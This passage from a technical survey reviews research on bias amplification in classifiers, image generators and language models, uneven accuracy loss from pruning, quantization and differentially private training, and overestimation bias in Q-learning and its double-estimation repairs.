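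With $\epsilon = 0.3$ on CIFAR-100, amplification was strongest in the early epochs and declined as accuracy improved, though it rose slightly each time the step size was reduced. In those early epochs, the networks did well on images whose label matched the majority of their group and very badly on the rest.

This is what one would expect if networks learn the easiest useful feature first. Hall and colleagues tested that idea by swapping the roles, so that the network had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the object in each picture determined its group. With the same strength of correlation, the same kind of network dampened the bias early in training, but most of the dampening later disappeared.

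In another experiment, Hall and colleagues varied the difficulty gradually by overlaying two CIFAR-10 photographs, one that determined the class and one that determined the group, and changing how visible each was. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint. The amplification measure began to rise once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and became positive when the group picture was dominant. Relative difficulty therefore seems to determine whether a network amplifies a correlation, and the training settings affect how much.

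The size of the training set had a less regular effect. Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, with the same number of updates each time. Amplification was lower for very small and very large sets than for those in between. They suspect that a network with few examples learns accidental patterns and misses the real correlation, so it has nothing to amplify. This experiment changes the data, so it isn't evidence of training bias, but it shows that collecting more examples can increase amplification before reducing it.

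They advise developers to consider amplification as well as accuracy when tuning capacity, weight decay and training time. This requires group labels, which developers often lack or prefer not to collect. The benefit may also be hard to detect in real photographs. Wang and Russakovsky trained three standard architectures five times each on pictures of celebrities, but could not rank them because the amplification scores varied so much between runs. Changing the ratio of majority to minority examples did make a clear difference to the scores.

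Some amplification also comes from requiring the network to answer yes or no, much as PULSE turned cats into dogs. Suppose that, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a network recognizes the object in half of the pictures and can tell only whether the other half are inverted. Of the inverted pictures it can't recognize, 30% are positive, so the most accurate guess for each is "negative". The network therefore labels 15% of all inverted pictures positive and 85% of the ordinary ones, which gives an amplification of 0.15. Reporting probabilities instead would remove this amplification.

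Wang and Russakovsky moved a single cut-off for everyone, which would not help here because the two groups' errors are in opposite directions. Hall and colleagues scored only yes-or-no answers, so their results combine this effect with whatever else the networks learned.

### Amplification without a correlation

*DPA* (2024), which proposes a replacement for the directional measure, shows in a simulation that with balanced data the measure stays at zero however biased the model's predictions are. This happens because every $s_{at}$ is the same when no group goes with either label, so each excess of positives cancels against the matching shortage of negatives. The absence of amplification at $\epsilon = 0$ in the experiments by Hall and colleagues is therefore a result of the formula and not evidence about the networks.

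Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare errors instead of predicted labels, which lets them study balanced groups. A developer can train one shared model for two groups or a separate model for each. Even separate models may have unequal errors, because one group's labels are noisier or harder to predict. The theory divides the gap in the shared model by the gap between the separate ones:

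$$\text{ADD} = \frac{\big|R_2(\hat{f}) - R_1(\hat{f})\big|}{\big|R_2(\hat{f}_2) - R_1(\hat{f}_1)\big|}.$$

$R_s$ is the expected error on new examples from group $s$, $\hat{f}$ is the shared model, and $\hat{f}_1$ and $\hat{f}_2$ are the separate ones. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.15 and the shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.20, the gap doubles and the ratio is 2. Any value above 1 counts as amplification. However, the ratio compares only the gaps, so a shared model with errors of 0.05 and 0.12 has a ratio of 1.4 even though its errors are lower for both groups than those of the separate models.

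The theory covers ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The inputs first pass through a fixed random linear map, whose number of outputs represents the size of a network. Subramonian and colleagues let the numbers of examples, input features and parameters grow in fixed proportion to one another. Random fluctuations then average out, and a set of equations gives the error for each group.

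The equations predict amplification even when the groups are the same size and no feature is a misleading clue to the label, as long as the groups differ in the spread of their features and in the true relation between features and labels. If there are more features than examples, the ratio peaks when the shared model has as many parameters as examples. A model of that size can just fit every training label, including the noise, and its errors on new data rise sharply. The ratio stays above 1 for larger models. In large models, amplification is strongest when the numbers of features and examples are about equal.

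The same equations predict the opposite for some smaller models. With two equal groups, each separate model trains on half of the examples, so its errors peak at half as many parameters as the shared model's. When there are enough features, the gap between the separate models becomes very large at that size, and exceeds the shared model's gap.

Unequal label noise can also reverse the effect. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong label. A convolutional network trained on both colours made similar errors on each, whereas the errors of networks trained separately on each colour differed noticeably. The shared network can apply what it learns from the cleaner red labels to green digits, while a network trained only on green digits has only the noisy labels to learn from.

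The linear setting leaves out much of what the image experiments suggest is important. The first layer is random and fixed, so the model can't learn features, and so can't learn easy ones before hard ones. The model predicts a number rather than a class, so it doesn't apply a cut-off. The theory also assumes that inputs are roughly normally distributed, and it represents longer training as a weaker penalty on the weights.

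Under that approximation, the ratio stays near 1 early in training and rises later in models with more parameters than examples. Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification early in training. The two results are compatible because the first concerns a gap in errors and the second an exaggerated correlation in the predicted labels. However, stopping training early may limit the first kind of amplification while leaving the second at its strongest.

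### Image generators and the choice of comparison

Text-to-image models also seem to amplify bias. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training pictures for 62 occupations. On average, the sex ratio in the generated pictures was 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than in the training pictures.

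Much of this came from comparing unlike texts. The prompts named an occupation and never a sex, but 59.5% of the training captions mentioned one, and people tend to mention what is unusual. Captions contained such a word for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions left sex out. The model's own engineers were 10% female, so it had reproduced the relevant part of its data. As Seshadri and colleagues made the texts more alike, the amplification shrank:

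| Texts compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts and all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Standard prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Standard prompts and the most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words reused as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 understates what the model adds, because a caption that mentions a woman tells the model what to draw. The 2.05 is a better estimate, and it is still statistically distinguishable from zero. About five sixths of the original effect was therefore an artefact of the comparison. Users do write short prompts without gender words, so they will still see skewed pictures, but in this case the skew comes mainly from the data.

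In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained image generators that take no prompts, to avoid the problem of prompts. They used pictures of faces and clothes with known attributes and applied the same classifier to the real and generated pictures. Attributes that are clearly present or absent shifted by only 0.71 points on average for faces and 0.98 for clothes. The shifts were at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes when the attributes came in degrees.

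Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the classifier's cut-off. If many pictures lie close to it, a tiny change in appearance moves many of them across the cut-off, so the count changes far more than the pictures do. But the generator also mattered, since BigGAN, an older type, produced larger shifts than a diffusion model of similar image quality trained on the same faces. That is evidence of training bias, although the measure ignores direction, so some shifts may have weakened a skew.

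Later work on much larger data sets doesn't settle how large the effect is. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the apparent sex of people in a collection of several hundred million captioned pictures. They counted how often women and men appear with each of thousands of words, and found that a straight line through these counts predicts 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A straight line would fit perfectly even if a model exactly doubled every skew in its data, so the remaining 30–40% isn't a measure of amplification. The result is strong evidence that the data determine which words a model associates with which sex, but it can't show whether training strengthened those associations.

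Some studies measure "amplification" by comparing a model's output with the real world instead of with its training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that 74% of US teachers are women, compared with 17% of the teachers in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. That gap could come entirely from the training data, without the model exaggerating anything.

### Language models

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the language model OLMo 7B with its training text, which the developers had published. In a sample of that text, only 28 of 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The base model slightly exaggerated the shortage of women, and versions fine-tuned to follow instructions reduced it. This comparison has the same weakness as the first one for Stable Diffusion, because it sets counts of gendered words in sentences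 that people wrote for all sorts of purposes against the model's answers to neutral prompts about an occupation. That mismatch could easily produce a slight difference.

Other models depart from their data without exaggerating each correlation. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines speech translation systems whose training text skews masculine overall. None of the systems closely followed the more frequent gender of each term, and the skew in their output reflected the overall masculine skew of the text.

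Fine-tuning can also push a model away from the skew in its data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' sex. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after direct preference optimization and 3.14 times after RLVR. If half of the base model's workers had been women, these ratios would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% women. Occupational stereotypes remained, and carpenters and mechanics were still nearly always men.

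Simple counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the supervised examples, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The shift looks like fine-tuning bias, but the study can't separate the effect of the procedure from that of the data, because each stage introduced new examples or tasks and Gadhia and colleagues counted words only for the first. They also gave the base model a text to continue and the later versions an instruction, which could account for part of the first jump. The three later versions received the same instruction, but the confidence intervals for their odds overlap widely, so the apparent rise from stage to stage may be due to chance.

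## Pruning and privacy noise: accuracy lost unevenly across groups

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero so that the network uses less memory and runs faster. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence the model, which makes it hard to tell from the model whether that record was in the training data. Both usually lower overall accuracy, and Hooker's 2021 essay pointed out that some groups can lose much more than others.

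### Why small weights can matter to rare cases

Magnitude pruning, the usual method, removes the weights closest to zero, often in stages during training so that the remaining weights can adjust. A weight tends to grow when many examples push it in the same direction, so the weights for a feature that helps with only a few dozen pictures are more likely to stay small than those for a feature that helps with thousands. Removing these small weights hardly changes the average loss, but the network may lose most of what it had learned about the few pictures that depended on them. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the main pruning experiments measured errors and did not trace individual weights.

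Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can raise the loss of a group $a$:

$$R(a) \;\le\; \|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\|^2 \;+\; \text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $R(a)$ is the rise in the group's loss, and $\Delta$ is the change in the weights from pruning, which is the same for every group. Before pruning, the group's loss has gradient $g_a$ and maximum curvature $\lambda(H_a)$, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Curvature tends to be high for groups with many examples near the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the weights can change the model's answer.

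A group's size affects its gradient. At the end of training, the average gradient over all examples is close to zero. If 90% of the examples are common and 10% are rare, then $0.9\,g_{\text{common}} + 0.1\,g_{\text{rare}} = 0$, so the rare group's gradient is nine times as long as the common group's and points the opposite way. Pruning can therefore raise the rare group's loss much more, but the gradient's length determines only the maximum increase. Because the two gradients are opposed, a small change in the weights that hurts one group helps the other, and the equation doesn't determine which group benefits.

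### The pruning experiments

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks from fresh starting weights at each level of pruning, and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also tried quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits.

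| Version of the network | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

At the study's 5% significance level, about 50 classes would show a change by chance, so the results for 30% pruning and 16-bit weights are weak evidence. The result for 90% pruning is far more than chance would produce. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

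Besides rare images, pruning disproportionately affected images that were poorly labelled or required fine distinctions. Hooker and colleagues identified images where pruning changed the networks' most common answer, and asked 85 people to describe a sample of them alongside other images. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. About 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

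Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, turned to social groups. They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to decide whether a person was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The errors changed as follows:

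| Error rate | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people called not blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the rate rose by about half for men and by only 6% for women, and they connect this to the shortage of blond men. But the people in that row are not blond, and non-blond men are common in the collection. Blond men are in the second row, where the error rate rose by 5.3 percentage points for them and 7.7 for blond women. The original networks already missed most blond men, so they had less accuracy to lose on that group. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes, but by 36% for people not labelled young and 21% for those labelled young. The experiment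 shows that a small drop in overall accuracy can hide larger changes within groups, but not that the rarest group always loses most.

Tran and colleagues' results were closer to the simple account when they pruned networks that classify faces by ethnicity. Accuracy for white people, 42% of the data, held steady or rose, while accuracy for the group labelled "Others", 7% of the data, fell sharply. To reduce such gaps, they required each group's loss during training to match the overall loss. In a small network with 90% of its weights removed, this constraint cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. With 70% removed, the constraint widened the gap slightly, from 15.2 to 16.3 points. Without the constraint, the gap was smaller at 90% pruning than at 30%, so heavier pruning does not always widen the gap.

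### How private training cuts large gradients

A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, modifies gradient descent. At each step, it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch and clips any longer than a limit $C$ to $g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the batch size. Clipping limits each record's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

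Suppose a common example has the gradient (1, 0) and a rare one has the gradient (0, 10), which is larger because the network still classifies the rare example badly. Their average is (0.5, 5). Clipping with $C = 1$ leaves the common example's gradient unchanged but shortens the rare one's to (0, 1), which cuts the rare example's influence on the average by 90%. The average becomes (0.5, 0.5).

Now suppose a batch contains nine such common examples and one rare one. The gradients add up to (9, 10) before clipping and (9, 1) after it. Noise with a typical size of 0.8 is less than a tenth of the common examples' total but almost as large as the rare example's clipped gradient. Without clipping, the rare example's gradient would have been long enough to make up for being outnumbered and to stand out from the noise.

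Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, observed the combined effect of clipping and noise on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the model classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With private training at $\epsilon = 6.23$, it classified 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s correctly. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. With both, the average gradient for the 8s was still 110 after 60 epochs, versus about 11 for the common digits, and further training did not close the gap.

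Private training also reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces when the researchers trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. A tweet classifier lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. In nature photographs, the smaller classes generally lost the most accuracy, but accuracy on reptiles, one of the rarer classes, was high with and without privacy.

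The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment with the same number of 8s and a similar $\epsilon$ of 6.55, but a smaller step size. Private training lowered overall accuracy from 98.6% to 87.7%, and accuracy on the 8s from 92.9% to 24.9%.

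### Equal numbers, unequal losses

In most of these experiments, one group had few training examples, which fits the data-first view. Clipping shortens long gradients by the same rule regardless of who is in the picture, and the rare group's gradients may be long only because the network was trained on too few pictures of its members.

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, varied the share of men in 30,000 CelebA pictures and trained networks to detect smiles. When men made up 30% of the pictures, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points, even at a weak privacy setting. The gap changed little as the share of men fell from 30% to 1% and grew sharply only at 0.1%, whereas scarcity alone should have widened it steadily. The strictest privacy setting often gave the smallest gap among the private models, but only because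 the network was so inaccurate that its answers were closer to random for everyone.

Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by training a simple linear classifier to predict income from Dutch census records of 30,273 men and 30,147 women. Private training lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 64.8% for men and from 77.4% to 72.8% for women. Men lost about three times as much accuracy, although the two groups were about the same size and accuracy had started higher for men. Men also lost more in a US census data set, 7.4 points against 2.8 for women, even though they made up two thirds of the records.

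Scarcity is therefore not necessary for an unequal loss. The data still matter, though, because men had longer gradients in both data sets, perhaps because their incomes were harder to predict from the recorded features. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, explain how this can happen. They split the extra loss from each private training step into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise. The noise adds approximately

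$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,C^2\sigma^2$$

to the loss of group $a$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$ is the total curvature of the group's loss. The number of people in the group does not appear. Curvature is higher when a group's examples lie near the decision boundary or have large input values, and both can be true of a large group. In their experiments, too, group size was not the main factor.

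The evidence from balanced data is weaker for pruning. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each of its ten classes, and Hooker and colleagues (2019) found a significant relative change in accuracy for two of them after removing 90% of the weights. Chance alone would produce about one such class in every two such experiments.

### Whether better settings close the gap

Most early studies of private training reused settings that worked well for ordinary training. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues argued that this largely caused the unequal losses in accuracy. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested the argument on six data sets, trying up to 384 combinations of step size, batch size, training length and other settings on each. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six.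 Choosing the settings that gave the private model its highest accuracy narrowed the gap on two of those four, and eliminated it on one of the two, a data set for predicting re-arrest. It made no significant difference on the other two, CelebA and the digits with few 8s.

The result also depends on the measure. On US census data, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in how well the model ranked people by their chance of a high income. Demelius and colleagues conclude that the effects of the data and the algorithm are interrelated. Tuning can also weaken privacy, because each additional training run on private records can reveal a little more about them.

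Other repairs change the clipping rule. Global-Adapt, a variant of DP-SGD, shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. In the earlier example, dividing every gradient by ten would turn the total of (9, 10) into (0.9, 1), which preserves its direction but leaves both parts barely larger than the noise. Demelius and colleagues found that, after tuning, this variant narrowed the accuracy gap on CelebA and the digits, which tuning alone had not done, but it seldom improved their other measures of fairness.

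Xu and colleagues instead give each group its own clipping limit, higher for groups with more long gradients. They report that this makes the accuracy losses equal. The method requires group labels during training, and the groups no longer receive equally strong privacy protection.

### Language models

Private training can affect a language model in a similar way, by favouring common words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained small models to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Although the private and ordinary versions were both about 18% accurate overall, the private ones did worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and much better for people with extremely small vocabularies. The private models tended to predict very common words, which suited the second group.

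Recent results for quantized language models are less regular. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models before and after rounding their weights, so the training data are the same. On one test of generated answers, stronger quantization made every model more likely to favour some groups over others. When the researchers used the models' probabilities instead, the effect was below 2%. A likely reason is that a slight shift in probability can change which of two nearly tied answers a model gives, much as a cut-off exaggerates small differences in image classifiers.

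On another test, the direction of the change depended on how the weights were rounded. The original LLaMA model scored 6.1 for the difference in favourable outcomes between groups. The GPTQ method raised this to 13.8 with 8-bit weights but lowered it to 0.2 with 4-bit weights, which are more heavily compressed. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which uses 13 benchmarks, also concludes that quantization may amplify or suppress social bias. Rounding clearly changes how these models treat different groups, but the direction varies so much that the change is hard to call systematic.

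## Q-learning agents that overestimate the value of their actions

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that Watkins introduced in 1989. Agents trained with it tend to expect more reward from their actions than they receive. This overestimation comes from a single step in the update formula.

### Action values and the update

The value of an action in a given state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 0.37. An agent that knew all the action values could act perfectly by picking the highest-valued action in each state.

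Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates and improves them through experience. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm changes the estimate as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The target is the reward plus the discounted maximum, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the highest estimate in the next state is 10. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the current estimate is 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new estimate is 8. Most of this target is an estimate rather than reward the agent has received.

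### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose the next state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54 because taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. With two actions, the average is 0.56. This overestimation is maximization bias, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls the optimizer's curse.

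In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) worked out how errors in estimated action values bias Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate. If $n$ actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between $-w$ and $w$, the highest estimate is too high by $w(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. If one action is so much better than the rest that the errors can't change the ranking, the bias disappears. They therefore expected more bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

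The update then passes the error back to earlier states. For example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With five possible actions and $w$ = 0.1, the maximum can be too high by 0.067 at each step. The final action has the correct value of 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, the estimate one step earlier is 0.98 × (1 + 0.067) = 1.045, although the true value is 0.98. Two steps earlier, the estimate is 0.98 × (1.045 + 0.067) = 1.090 and the true value is 0.960. The estimates rise with distance from the goal when they should fall, so choosing the action with the highest value can lead the robot away from the goal.

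This is a worst case, in which every update along the path has the full error. But when Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot with five actions, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, even though the largest possible reward was 1.

### Using one estimate to choose and another to value

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, which *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) identifies as the root of the bias. The classic repair, which van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010), separates the two jobs. The algorithm keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update one of them, chosen at random. The update for table A is

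$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_B(s',a^*) - Q_A(s,a)\Big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a').$$

Table A determines which action looks best, and table B supplies its value. An action may look best in A only because A overestimates it, but B is learned from different experiences and is unlikely to contain the same error. In the example with ten worthless actions, the value taken from B averages 0, which is correct.

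Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing, which pays $0. After 100,000 rounds, each updating every action, Q-learning's estimates of the value of every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. A better schedule for reducing the step size lowered this to about $9.60. Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to reach the correct values eventually, but 100,000 rounds were far too few. Double Q-learning approached them much faster.

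More experience reduces the bias because it makes the estimates more accurate, but the improvement can be slow. For a simple problem with random rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower limit on the bias that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce the limit only tenfold.

### The Atari experiments

Q-learning can overestimate action values even when payouts are not random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed this with ten actions that were equally good in every state. They fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a sample of states, leaving out different states for each action. The curves were wrong in different places, so the highest curve at each state was almost always above the true value. More flexible curves, which passed through every sampled point, gave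 larger overestimates. Since the sampled values were exact, the overestimates came from fitting the curves and taking the highest estimate.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then examined DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network receives the last four frames of an Atari video game and outputs a value for each possible action. They compared these values with the discounted rewards that the trained agents actually collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested, by varying amounts. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose.

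Their fix, Double DQN, changes only how the target is calculated. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, refreshed every 10,000 steps, because constantly changing targets make training unstable. Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the older copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues left all other settings unchanged, although earlier researchers had tuned them for DQN. They also tested a tuned version that refreshes the copy less often and explores less. The table shows scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

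| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, up to 5 minutes: median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Usual start, up to 5 minutes: mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Start from human play, up to 30 minutes: median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Start from human play, up to 30 minutes: mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The medians are the better guide, since a few games with scores above 1,000% raise the means. Double DQN's estimates were also much closer to the rewards its agents collected, and training on Asterix and Wizard of Wor was far more stable. The games and their rewards stayed the same while the target changed, so the comparison is close to a fixed-data test and is strong evidence that the target formula causes much of the overestimation.

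The evidence that reducing overestimation improves play is more mixed. In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. Double DQN scored 180% on Asterix, compared with 70% for DQN, but 21% on Centipede, compared with 63% for DQN.

### Underestimation in the repairs

Double estimation removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and every estimate in both tables has a normal error with standard deviation 1. Table A selects the better action only 76% of the time. Table B's estimate of the selected action is unbiased, so the average result is 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76, which is below the best action's true value of 1. The maximum of a single table would average about 1.20, which is too high. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too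 low whenever the first table may pick an inferior action.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues showed in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) that this error can keep an agent from finding the best policy. In their example, the agent can stay in its current state for a reward of 1.1 per step, or get a reward of 1 for moving to a state that gives 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. The estimation errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

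Suppose the algorithm values the first state at 100.16. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 100. The gap is small compared with the errors, so staying has the higher estimate in the first set only 62% of the time. The second set values the chosen action without bias, which gives an average of 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16. This equals the starting value, so the estimate does not tend to move towards 110.

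A run of lucky errors can move double Q-learning's estimates far enough from 100 for them to settle on the correct value of 110, but this may take a long time. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, nearly a third of the runs had not found the best solution after 200,000 iterations. Ordinary Q-learning is no better in this example. With the same errors, it would value both states at about 133, rather than the correct 110, and choose to stay only about 60% of the time.

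Ren and colleagues found the same flaw in clipped double Q-learning, which uses the smaller of two estimates as the target's value. According to *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), clipped double Q-learning is the most widely used countermeasure to overestimation in actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside the value estimates. Ren and colleagues propose a partial fix that adds a lower limit to the target, computed by planning with a simplified model of the game built from the agent's stored experience. This improved scores on a set of Atari games, but errors in the simplified model could make the limit too high and bring overestimation back.

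### Training two value functions

Double DQN's two networks tend to make similar errors, because one is an older copy of the other. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their algorithm, DDQL, follows the 2010 method more closely by training two value functions on different random batches of stored experience. Each function chooses actions whose values the other estimates. The two functions share every layer of the network except the last.

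DDQL overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its overall score was 31% higher. The improvement does not seem to come from DDQL training half as often per frame of play, since training Double DQN half as often did not raise its scores. On a subset of 11 games, DDQL still overestimated less when it trained as often as Double DQN. But its scores fell, perhaps because the network overfitted its stored experience, a problem related to agents' over-reliance on early experience.

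Making the value functions more independent reduced the estimates further but did not improve play. With two separate networks, the algorithm often underestimated the value of its actions, and its overall score was 23% above Double DQN's instead of 31%. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made the scores much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less overestimation does not necessarily mean better performance, because the changes that reduce it also affect how well the networks learn.

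Recent theory supports the concern that ordinary Q-learning overestimates action values. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes how quickly Q-learning's errors shrink and finds that the main term in the upper bound on overestimation is $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ times the one for underestimation, a factor of 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) also derives separate bounds for the two kinds of error, but cautions that a difference between upper bounds need not appear in every run.

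Overestimation can be worse when several agents act together, because the maximum then covers every combination of their actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. *QSIM* (2026) shows that an upper limit on the bias grows with the square root of the number of agents.

### When overestimation does no harm

If an agent overestimates the value of every available action by the same amount, it still ranks the actions in the same order and behaves the same way. DQN, for example, played Pong well despite slightly overestimating its values. Unequal errors can change which action the agent chooses. In roulette, Q-learning overvalued all the bets almost equally but correctly valued walking away at 0, so the agent would have kept betting.

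The size of the error in an agent's value estimates does not reliably predict how much reward the agent loses. Van Hasselt compared Q-learning and double Q-learning in a small maze with random rewards. After 10,000 steps, their estimates of the value of the best action at the start were about equally inaccurate, but double Q-learning earned much more reward per step.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Maxmin Q-learning* that overestimation can help an agent explore. In their example, the agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 or enter a state with eight actions whose rewards vary widely around a common average. When that average was +0.1, entering the state was the better choice. Overestimation drew the agent towards it, and Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning underestimated the state and settled on a poor policy. When the average was −0.1, double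 Q-learning was fastest.

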